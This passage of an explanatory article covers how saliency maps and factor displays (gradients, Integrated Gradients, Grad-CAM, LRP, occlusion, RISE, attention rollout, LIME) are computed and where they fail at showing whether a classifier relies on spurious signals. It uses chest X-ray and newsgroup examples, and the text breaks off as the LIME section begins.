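# Saliency maps and factor displays as tools for judging whether a neural network is working as intended

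## What saliency maps and factor displays are, and what they are meant to tell

A saliency map is a picture laid over a neural network's input to show how much each part influenced a given output. A factor display is a list or bar chart of factors, such as words or symptoms, with the weight each had in the output. A neural network computes its outputs with millions of numerical parameters that nobody can read directly, and both displays give people some idea of what an output was based on. Developers use them to check whether a model relies on the right evidence. People who work with a finished model use them to decide whether to accept a particular output.

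Chest X-rays show why such a check is useful. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia and tested them on images from three American hospital systems. They scored the networks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of the sick above the healthy. A network trained on images from two of the systems scored 0.931 on new images from those two, but only 0.815 on images from the third. One likely reason is that 34.2% of the images from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the other. Sorting patients by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861. The hospital was also easy to recognise from the image. A separate network trained to do this was right more than 99.9% of the time for the two training hospitals, and its heatmaps (saliency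 maps in colour) strongly highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

That heatmap comes from the network that named hospitals, so it cannot show whether a pneumonia network used the lung or the tag. Zech's essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* has more relevant examples, with heatmaps of networks trained to detect disease. For one patient, the network put the probability of pneumonia at 5%, which is high compared with the dataset's average of 1.2%. The suspicious signs were in the lower right lung, but the heatmap had negative values on two of the most worrying areas there and its largest positive values along the bottom edge of the image. Another image's heatmap had positive values on the printed word PORTABLE. Technicians take portable scanners to patients who are too ill to leave their beds.

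### The two kinds of display

These networks are classifiers, meaning they estimate which of several classes an input belongs to. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the known answers for a set of examples, called the training data. The network computes a raw number for each class, called a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. An attribution is the number that a method assigns to one part of the input, or to one factor, as its share in the output. Saliency maps and factor displays are two ways of drawing attributions.

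The easiest saliency map to understand is made by covering parts of an image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a small gray square across a photograph and recorded how the network's output changed at each position. In one of their examples, retold in Bau's *Salience Maps* (2024), the output "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face and hardly at all on most of the picture. This method takes hundreds of runs of the network for each image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made a map with one backward pass by computing the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. They ranked the pixels by the size of this rate.

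The standard illustration of a factor display is a patient with suspected flu. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) imagine a doctor who sees the model's output, "flu", next to a short list of weighted factors. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. They also give a real example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of test posts. A bar chart of the most heavily weighted words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Factors can also be features inside the network rather than parts of the input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows such features from an image network as small pictures, many of which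 resemble things a person would name, such as a floppy ear or a dog's snout.

The term "saliency map" has an older meaning, which still causes some confusion. In vision science it is a map of how much each place in a scene stands out from its surroundings, and so of where the eyes are likely to go first. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, computed one from contrasts in colour, brightness and orientation, building on an earlier proposal by Koch and Ullman. In a street scene their program picked out an orange telephone box first. This kind of map depends only on the picture and involves no classifier. The newer kind, which is the only one that matters for judging a network, also depends on a particular model and a particular output, so two models can have different maps for the same X-ray.

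### What "working as intended" requires

A model that works as intended gives right answers, bases them on the right evidence, and continues to do both in new conditions. Ordinary testing checks whether the answers are right, usually on data that resemble the training data, and the newsgroup classifier passed that kind of test.

It had learned a spurious signal, an input feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Such signals often lead to failure later. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in many of the images labelled "collapsed lung", and a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. In an emergency department, it would then miss the patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones doctors need it to find.

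The PORTABLE label is a harder case. Doctors everywhere order portable scans for very sick patients, so a network that raises its estimate for portable scans may well keep its accuracy at a new hospital. Zech's essay still counts this as a fault, because the doctor ordered the scan to find out what is in the lungs and already knows that the patient is in bed. Whether a signal is spurious therefore depends partly on what users want the model for, which no display can show.

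### Auditors and operators

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model from trusting a prediction. An auditor judges whether a whole model is sound, usually before anyone deploys it, while an operator must accept or reject a single output.

An operator and an auditor can reach different conclusions from the same display. One heatmap in Zech's essay, from a network that detects enlarged hearts, has high values on both the patient's massive heart and the PORTABLE label. An operator can accept the network's output because the heart is enlarged, but an auditor should be worried because the estimate apparently varies with the type of scanner. Conversely, an auditor can approve a sound model that still makes mistakes, and that approval does not help an operator spot them. The operator needs a display that looks different when the output is wrong.

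An operator needs well-calibrated trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty, and calibration as the match between that trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, let a faulty navigation system run for 24 hours without intervening, until the ship ran aground. People with too little trust reject equipment that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

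Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow from trust, and researchers now mostly judge it case by case. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when a person rejects right advice. A person's overall level of trust can be correct while their individual decisions are poor. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an operator accepts 90 of its outputs at random. The acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but on average the operator has accepted nine of the ten wrong outputs and rejected nine right ones. Full trust calibration covers both the overall level and the single case, and experimenters have to measure them separately.

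### From a display to a verdict

*Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* shows two heatmaps for pneumonia images, one of which marks some area outside the lungs. The researchers report that this happened in only a few images, and conclude that marks outside the lungs are not decisive for the output. This conclusion assumes that the display is faithful to the model, that the viewer reads it correctly, that the viewer knows which evidence is legitimate, and that good evidence in the cases seen implies good behaviour elsewhere. If any of these four assumptions is false, the conclusion is unsupported. An experiment on saliency maps typically tests only one of them, so results that seem to conflict may concern different assumptions.

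Faithfulness is how closely an attribution matches what the model's output really depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing a display is to people. A display can have either without the other. They regard a plausible but unfaithful display as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge sees a defendant's risk prediction and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model really produced it. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting a display, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one.

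Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a good example of why these maps are hard to judge. A network classified a photograph of a dog guarding a book as "greyhound". Two gradient-based maps marked the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces coarse heatmaps, marked only the book. The Grad-CAM map may have been wrong, or the network may have used the book. There is no correct map to compare these with, and a viewer who dismisses the Grad-CAM map because it looks odd is assuming that the network works properly, which is what the map was supposed to help check.

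Much published evidence in favour of maps is evidence of plausibility. For the chest X-ray classifier *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps, all from images that the model had classified correctly. They gave the heatmaps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility, though they noted attention to visible artifacts in 9% of them. The ratings show that the marks usually fell where a doctor would expect them. Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse, even for people who know the difference. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a medical review, warns that heatmaps can persuade without being faithful, and then recommends, among other checks, comparing them with experts' annotations. On Jacovi and Goldberg's account, that comparison also measures plausibility, because the experts mark what a model should use.

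Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display for a text classifier that highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have no connection with how the classifier works. Such a display would help an operator but be useless to an auditor. Because any simplified account of a model loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than demand perfect faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

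Even a faithful map can be misread. In Zech's heatmaps, green and yellow mark regions that raised the estimate of disease, and blue and purple mark regions that lowered it, so colour on a diseased lung may mean that the network treated that region as evidence against pneumonia. Simonyan and colleagues' maps show only the strength of the influence, not its direction. A more serious problem is that a map shows where the network found evidence but not what that evidence was. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from one hospital system into 49 regions and found that, on average, the network could identify the system with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them. Traces of the hospital system were therefore spread over most of the image. A pneumonia classifier could rely on such traces inside the lungs, and its heatmap would still highlight the lungs as a doctor would want.

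Viewers also need to know what good evidence would look like. It is easy to recognize in the newsgroup posts, and a radiologist can recognize it for pneumonia. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians examined heatmaps of a network that inferred a patient's sex from a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which doctors do not know how to do themselves. The physicians could not identify any clinically meaningful part of the recording to which the network consistently responded, and they could not tell a sound basis from a spurious one. This is a general problem for such displays, because experts are least able to judge them when the network finds patterns the experts don't know.

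The remaining assumption is that the cases the viewer has seen represent all the others. Bau points out that each map covers a single input. An auditor can look at only a limited number of maps, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure that picks a small, varied set of examples to inspect. This helps with patterns already present in the data, but not with a scanner or a group of patients that the data do not contain. Zech and colleagues discovered the drop in performance at the third hospital system by running the network on that system's images, then used heatmaps to look for a cause.

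## How saliency maps are computed

Saliency methods can produce different maps for the same network and picture, as they did for the dog guarding the book, because they calculate different quantities. Some measure how the score changes when the pixels change slightly. Others compare the picture with a blank one, combine values from inside the network, or hide parts of the picture and run the network again.

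Every method starts with a trained network, one input and one output to explain, usually the score of the most probable class. The network computes this score in a forward pass. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and puts most of the results through a simple function, typically the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A backward pass then works from the score back to the input, using the chain rule to find how fast the score changes with each number along the way. Standard software includes backward passes because training a network also requires them.

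### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

For images very close to the original, a deep network's score can be approximated by a weighted sum of pixel values. The gradient supplies the weights, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score. Simonyan and colleagues based their maps on this approximation. A colour pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest in absolute value. A bright point on such a map marks a pixel to which the score is sensitive, though that pixel may have contributed little to the score.

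They used the raw score because a class's probability can rise simply when other classes' scores fall, so a map based on probability would mix evidence about several classes. Probabilities also level off near 100%, so when a model is very confident, the gradients of its probabilities are close to zero even on important pixels, as Sankaran points out in the course notes *Saliency Maps*.

Displaying gradients as colours also requires choosing whether to keep their signs and how to handle extreme values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a ball. If the ball is dark and the background bright, making the ball's pixels brighter lowers the score for "ball", so their gradients are negative. If the ball is white and the background dark, they are positive. For ordinary photographs, where the sign can vary in this way, the researchers got clearer pictures from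 absolute values. For handwritten digits, which are always white in the dataset they used, the sign is informative. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the software caps these values, for example at the 99th percentile, the map can come out almost entirely black.

Some developers multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. This makes sense for a weighted sum, where weight times value is what a pixel adds to the total. But a pixel with the value 0, usually black, always gets an attribution of 0, so a black ball on a white background will be missing from the map even if the network recognises it. The multiplication can also copy sharp edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look more precise than the gradients are.

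Raw gradient maps are usually speckled. To find out why, Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to notice and followed the gradients of one pixel. These changed considerably, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. The speckle may therefore come from small and meaningless fluctuations. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to n copies of the image, computes a gradient map M for each and takes the average:

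SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

*SmoothGrad* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little further change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. These settings were chosen by looking at the maps. The paper concedes that the scattered pixels the maps highlight could matter to the network, in which case smoothing removes true information. Averaging can also introduce errors, since some noisy copies contain impossible pixel values, such as darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these copies.

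### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a function's output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. If the actual input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0, the output is 1 for the actual input and 0 for the baseline. Only x differs, so x must be responsible for the whole increase. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there, which researchers call saturation. SmoothGrad hardly helps in this case. With noise at 20% of the range from 0 to 2, fewer than 1% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the function still slopes, so the average gradient stays below 0.01.

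Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by adding up gradients along the way from the baseline to the input. If x is the input, x′ the baseline and F the output, the attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 to 1, and each pixel moves in a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value. With a black baseline, the picture gradually brightens. In the example, the input at α is 2α. The gradient is 1 while α is below one half and 0 after that, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. Occlusion, which replaces the input with the baseline and records the drop in output, also gives f(2) − f(0) = 1.

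The two methods agree here because there is only one input. When there are many, the pixel attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to F(x) − F(x′), a useful property called completeness. It holds because each small step along the path changes the output by each pixel's gradient times that pixel's small change, summed over all pixels. Adding up the steps gives the total difference in output, and the formula divides this total among the pixels. Each attribution is therefore an amount of score, whereas a plain gradient is a rate of change. If a photograph scores 9 for "cat" and the black image scores 1, the attributions sum to 8.

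Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. This check can detect errors in the arithmetic but not a poorly chosen baseline.

The baseline should have a score near zero and contain no sign of any object. A black image and an image of random noise both meet these conditions, but they can produce different maps. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 for every black pixel, so its attribution is also 0 and the black ball disappears here too. An attribution is positive if the pixel's change from its baseline value raised the output, and negative if it lowered it. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan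 and colleagues drew positive values in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions came out green and their interiors red, so a viewer used to seeing strong evidence in red would mistake the interiors for the evidence that raised the output.

The straight path used by Integrated Gradients is also a choice, and other paths can give different results. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, increases by 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 3). Along the straight line x₁ is always the smaller input, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the whole increase and x₂ nothing. Shapley values, a method for factor displays, change one input at a time and average over the possible orders, which gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. They defended the straight path with a proof that only this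 path meets certain formal requirements, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and prove new versions.

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. This layer's filters respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and its maps still record where those patterns occur, information that later layers discard.

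The calculation has three steps. A backward pass first finds the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map. Averaging the gradients over the Z cells of map k, written Aᵏ, then gives that map a single weight, αₖ. Finally, the method adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values with a ReLU:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ (summed over all cells)

Grad-CAM = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

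In a simple example, a network has only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and the class is "cat". Map 1 responds to pointed ears and map 2 to dogs' snouts. The gradients in the four cells of map 1 are 2, 0, 1 and 1, so its weight is 1. The gradients in map 2 are all −1, so its weight is −1.

| Cell | Map 1 (ears) | Map 2 (snouts) | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
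| Top right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The finished map highlights only the top left cell. The top right cell contains the strongest evidence against "cat", but it looks the same as the bottom right cell, which contains no evidence. The bottom left cell contains some evidence for "cat", but it isn't highlighted because its evidence against "cat" is stronger.

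Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to locate the object that belongs to the class. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other objects, and without the ReLU their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. But an operator deciding whether to accept an output may need the evidence that the ReLU removes. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −1 and 1, the sums become −4, 3, 1 and 0, and the ReLU leaves 3 in the top right cell and 1 in the bottom left. This second map locates the evidence against "cat", but developers have to compute it separately.

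For two widely used networks, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. Software enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap computed from them to the size of the photograph, so its smooth outlines come from the enlargement and contain no fine detail. Molnar's recipe in *Saliency Maps* also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 before colouring them, so red marks the strongest cell within that one map. If every value were a hundred times smaller, the picture would be identical, so the colours cannot show whether the evidence was strong.

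Grad-CAM also assumes that one weight per feature map is enough. If a pattern raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its average gradient is zero and it contributes nothing to the saliency map. But the method can explain any output that has a gradient, and the map changes with the output. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, asking the network for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" marked the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap.

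### Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation

Following the rules of calculus, an ordinary backward pass lets the gradient through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive during the forward pass, and replaces it with 0 otherwise. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which also replaces negative gradients with 0 at each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus's earlier deconvolutional network removed negative gradients but did not use the ReLU inputs from the forward pass.

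Suppose four ReLUs receive the inputs 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the gradients 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from the layer above. An ordinary backward pass sends on 0.4, 0, −0.5 and 0. The deconvolutional network sends on 0.4, 1.1, 0 and 0. Guided Backpropagation sends on only the 0.4. Because Guided Backpropagation does this at every layer, its final map leaves out all routes through neurons that would lower the output. Its maps look clean, with sharp outlines of eyes, whiskers and stripes, but *Striving for Simplicity* calls their values "imputed". They are no longer true gradients, so they cannot be used to predict how the score would respond to a change in a pixel.

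Guided Backpropagation maps can also be nearly the same whatever the class. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog where the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look very similar. To get both detail and a link to the class, they multiply the Guided Backpropagation map by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM determines which region is highlighted, but the fine lines within it still come from Guided Backpropagation. Those lines are therefore weak evidence that the network used precisely those details for that class.

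Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the score itself backward instead of a rate of change. The calculation starts with the whole score at the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each of their shares among the neurons of the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic version, each neuron's share depends on how much it contributed to the neuron above, which is its own value times the connecting weight. If a neuron has a relevance R, and the contributions z₁, z₂ and so on add up to its value, then

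share of neuron j = R × zⱼ / (z₁ + z₂ + …)

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 4, 2 and −3, the contributions sum to 3. The shares are then 8, 4 and −6, which still add up to 6. If the negative contribution were −5.9 instead, the sum would be only 0.1 and the shares would jump to 240, 120 and −354. Practical versions therefore add a small number, usually written ε, to keep the denominator away from zero, although this loses a little of the total relevance.

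LRP maps usually show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. The relevance values add up to roughly the score, but other rules for dividing the score also preserve the total, so this does not make the division correct. The result also depends on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, and LRP assigned relevance differently in each.

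### Occlusion and RISE

The methods above require access to the network's internal values. Occlusion, the method of Zeiler and Fergus's gray square, needs only its outputs, and its logic is closest to an ordinary experiment. For each position of the square, it calculates

importance of a region = score of the full image − score with the region covered

A positive result means the region supported the class, and a negative one means covering the region raised the score. The map depends on the square's size, its fill colour and how far it moves each time. Colour schemes also vary between maps. In Selvaraju and colleagues' occlusion maps, blue marks the evidence for the class, presumably because the colours show the remaining score, whereas red marks the evidence in the Grad-CAM maps beside them.

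Occlusion, which covers one region at a time, tests whether the network needed that region given everything else in the picture. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may leave the score for "dog" unchanged, and the map will mark neither. The same problem occurs with the function max(x₁, x₂) when both inputs are 1, because setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1. *AnswerMap* (2026) names this redundancy as a main weakness of occlusion.

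Covering part of an image also creates a picture unlike those the network was trained on, and the score may change for that reason alone. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label as a balloon. The fill colour is therefore a kind of baseline, and it raises the same difficulty as the baseline in Integrated Gradients.

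RISE hides many parts of the image at once, in random combinations. To make each mask, the program switches each cell of a small grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random distance. It then uses the mask to dim parts of the image. The soft edges avoid adding artificial outlines, and the coarse grid greatly reduces the number of possible masks. After running the network on thousands of masked images, the program averages the masks, giving more weight to those that produced a high score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's value more simply, ignoring the soft edges, as the average score over all the masks that leave the pixel visible.

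Because of this averaging, an irrelevant region can have a RISE value well above zero. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.8 when region A is visible and 0.2 when it is not, regardless of whether region B is visible. If each region is visible half the time, A gets a value of 0.8 and B gets 0.5, because A is visible in half of the masks that show B. Only the differences between regions are therefore informative. Petsiuk and colleagues colour the more important pixels redder. Their leading example is a picture of sheep in which the network also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep.

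Because RISE tries many combinations, it can detect some of the redundancy that occlusion misses. When a mask hides one of the two dogs, hiding the other as well noticeably changes the score. The drawback is that each map takes many runs, 4,000 to 8,000 according to *AnswerMap*. LIME also hides random parts, but it fits a small linear model to the resulting scores and belongs with the factor displays.

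### Attention maps in transformers

Most of these methods date from when convolutional networks were the usual image classifiers. Many newer models are transformers, which divide the input into tokens. In an image, a token is a small square patch, and in a text, it is a word or part of a word. The network represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates this list with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and the network computes new weights for each input. The original kind of image transformer also has a class token, which attention updates with information from the patches. The last layer computes the class scores from this token.

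The attention weights of one layer form a matrix A. Each row contains the weights that one receiving token assigns to all tokens, and these sum to 1. A layer usually computes several such matrices in parallel. The simplest map is made by averaging them and laying the values from the class token's row over the image patches. A bright patch is one whose token had a large weight in that layer. But after the first layer, each patch's token already contains information from other patches, so a large weight may not reflect what is visible in that patch.

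Attention rollout tries to correct for this by following the mixtures through all the layers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the rule as

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_(L−1), with R_0 = I

The identity matrix I is included because a layer adds its mixture to a token's existing content instead of replacing it. The factor ½ reflects the assumption that the old content and the new mixture always count equally. The finished map is the class token's row in the last R.

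Suppose the tokens are a class token C and two patches, P and Q. In each of two layers, C attends only to P, P attends only to Q, and Q attends only to itself. After one layer, the rollout row for C is one half C and one half P. After two layers, it is one quarter C, one half P and one quarter Q. Q appears in the map even though C never attended to it directly, because its information reached C through P.

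Raw attention and rollout maps are not specific to a class, because neither calculation uses a class score. An image transformer computes one set of attention weights for an image and produces the scores for all classes from the same final class token. A photograph of a cat and a dog therefore has the same rollout map whether we want to explain the "cat" score or the "dog" score. Attention weights are also never negative, so the map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A weight measures how much of a token's content entered the mixture, but not what that content was or whether later layers used it, so a token can have a large weight and still make no difference to the score.

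Methods that start from a class score still produce maps specific to that class in a transformer. Plain gradients work without changes. Grad-CAM needs the patch tokens rearranged into a grid. In the original vision transformer, developers must take these tokens from before the last block of layers, because after that block only the class token affects the scores and the gradients of the patch tokens are all zero.

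AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. The ordinary sharing rule handles weighted sums with fixed weights, but attention weights depend on the input. For each pair of tokens i and j, the network compares a list of numbers from token i, the query, with a list from token j, the key, to get a match value Zᵢⱼ. The softmax function turns each row of match values into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The network uses these weights to mix a third list from each token, the value.

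AttnLRP works back through these operations in reverse order. It gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. To pass relevance from the weights to the match values, it replaces the softmax with a linear approximation. The rule that Nishankar and colleagues print simplifies to

R(Zᵢⱼ) = Zᵢⱼ × [R(Aᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ × (sum of R(Aᵢₖ) over all k)]

The expression in square brackets compares the relevance a weight received with the share it would get from its size alone. If a large weight carried no more relevance than its size would suggest, the result is zero. Finally, the method splits each match value's relevance equally between the query and the key. Since the calculation starts from the score of one class, "cat" and "dog" can have different maps, and both can include negative values.

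Rollout and AttnLRP don't work properly on every type of transformer. Nishankar and colleagues examined seven image transformers and could apply the two methods properly to only one, the original design. The others lack the required kind of class token or use forms of attention that AttnLRP's published software has no rules for.

### Maps over words and image patches

The same calculations can produce maps over words. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Gradients and Integrated Gradients give each number an attribution, and developers usually add these up to get one value per token. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. Training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for "no information", even though it does not correspond to any word.

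A saliency map for text can colour words red for positive attributions, blue for negative ones and grey for values near zero. In one model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, "how many" was red for a numerical answer, as expected. The name "charles" was red for a yes-or-no answer, which points to an accidental pattern in the training questions. Occlusion also works on text, by deleting or replacing one word at a time, but the resulting sentence may be ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data.

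A model that writes text computes scores for the next token, adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, so each generated token has its own saliency map. In Sundararajan and colleagues' translation example, most of the attribution for the German word "morgen" went to "morning", and most of the attribution for "und" went to "and". The inputs for later tokens include the model's own earlier words as well as the user's, so a map limited to the prompt omits part of the influence. Attention weights also vary from one generated token to the next, but they do not show which tokens made the chosen word score higher than the alternatives, because all candidates for a position share the same weights.

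Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, turn the image into patch tokens and place them alongside the text, so a saliency map for a generated word can cover the image patches. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each patch token directly adds to the word's score. In every layer, they multiply the attention weight by the content the patch token passes on, and measure how much the result raises the score. They add these contributions over all the layers and set negative totals to zero with a ReLU. The map is specific to the word, unlike raw attention, but hides evidence against the word, as Grad-CAM does. It also omits information that reaches the word indirectly through other tokens. Gong and colleagues accept that other methods may be more faithful, but prefer theirs because it reuses values the model already computes.

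Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, so the image may have influenced the reasoning more than it influenced the final word. Gong and colleagues handle this with a form of rollout, multiplying the attention weights that link the patches to the reasoning tokens by those that link the reasoning tokens to the answer. The resulting map includes only influence that passed through the written reasoning, so it cannot show whether the model took the answer straight from the image and wrote reasoning that made no difference.

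All of this requires access to the model's internals, which companies often do not provide. *AnswerMap* uses only the probabilities of the output words, and its examples include maps from GPT-6-sol, obtained through OpenAI's API. The procedure cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands, shows the model each band alone, and asks, for example, whether it contains a certain object. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column. An 8-by-8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid.

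Showing a band alone tests whether it is sufficient for the model to recognise the object, whereas covering a region tests whether that region is necessary. This makes redundancy less of a problem, but multiplying the row and column results can mark the wrong places. If there is one dog in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all get a "yes", so the map also marks the two empty corners. The model is also answering a new question about each band, and it may have reached its original answer in some other way.

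### Access, cost and meaning

Nishankar and colleagues timed many of these methods on one graphics processor, averaging over 1,000 images and up to eight networks. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per map, Integrated Gradients 480, RISE 670 and occlusion about 11,000. These times depend heavily on the software and settings. For example, SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds and a plain gradient 32, although SmoothGrad computes many gradients for each map. The number of passes through the network is a better guide to the work a method inherently requires.

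| Method | Access needed | Cost per map | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Network internals | One forward and one backward pass | How fast would the score change if this pixel changed slightly? |
| SmoothGrad | Network internals | About 50 forward and backward passes | What is that rate on average over noisy copies of the image? |
| Integrated Gradients | Network internals and a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | How much of the change in score from the baseline belongs to this pixel, along a straight path? |
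| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | One forward and a partial backward pass | Where are the features that, on balance, raise the score of this class? |
| Guided Backpropagation | Network internals, with ReLUs | One forward and one altered backward pass | Which pixels connect to the output through positive signals only? |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Network internals and a rule for each type of layer | One forward and one altered backward pass | How does the score divide among the pixels under the chosen rules? |
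| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs | One run per position, plus one for the full image | How far does the score fall when this region disappears? |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs | Thousands of runs | What is the average score when this pixel is visible? |
| Raw attention | Attention weights | One forward pass | How much weight did this token have in one layer's mixture? |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights of all layers | One forward pass and some matrix multiplication | How much weight did this patch have across all layers, if each layer keeps half of the old content? |
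| AttnLRP | Network internals and rules for its type of attention | One forward and one altered backward pass | How does the score divide among the tokens, including through attention? |
| Direct contributions (Gong and colleagues) | Network internals | No passes beyond those that generate the text | How much did this patch directly add to the score of this word? |
| *AnswerMap* | Inputs and output probabilities | 16 runs for an 8-by-8 map | Does the model recognise the object in this row alone and in this column alone? |

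## How factor displays are computed

A factor display starts from a list of factors, which may be table columns (such as income and age), words, image segments or groups of features inside a network. Most methods then compare the model's output with and without certain factors, so they also need a rule for how to leave a factor out. The list and the rule can both change which factor gets the longest bar.

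### LIME

LIME, the method behind Ribeiro and colleagues' chart for the newsgroup post, fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single input. It first divides the input into parts that can be on or off. These are words in a text, or segments of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, in an image. Switching off a superpixel turns it grey. LIME then makes thousands of variants of the input by switching off random parts, and runs the complicated model on each.

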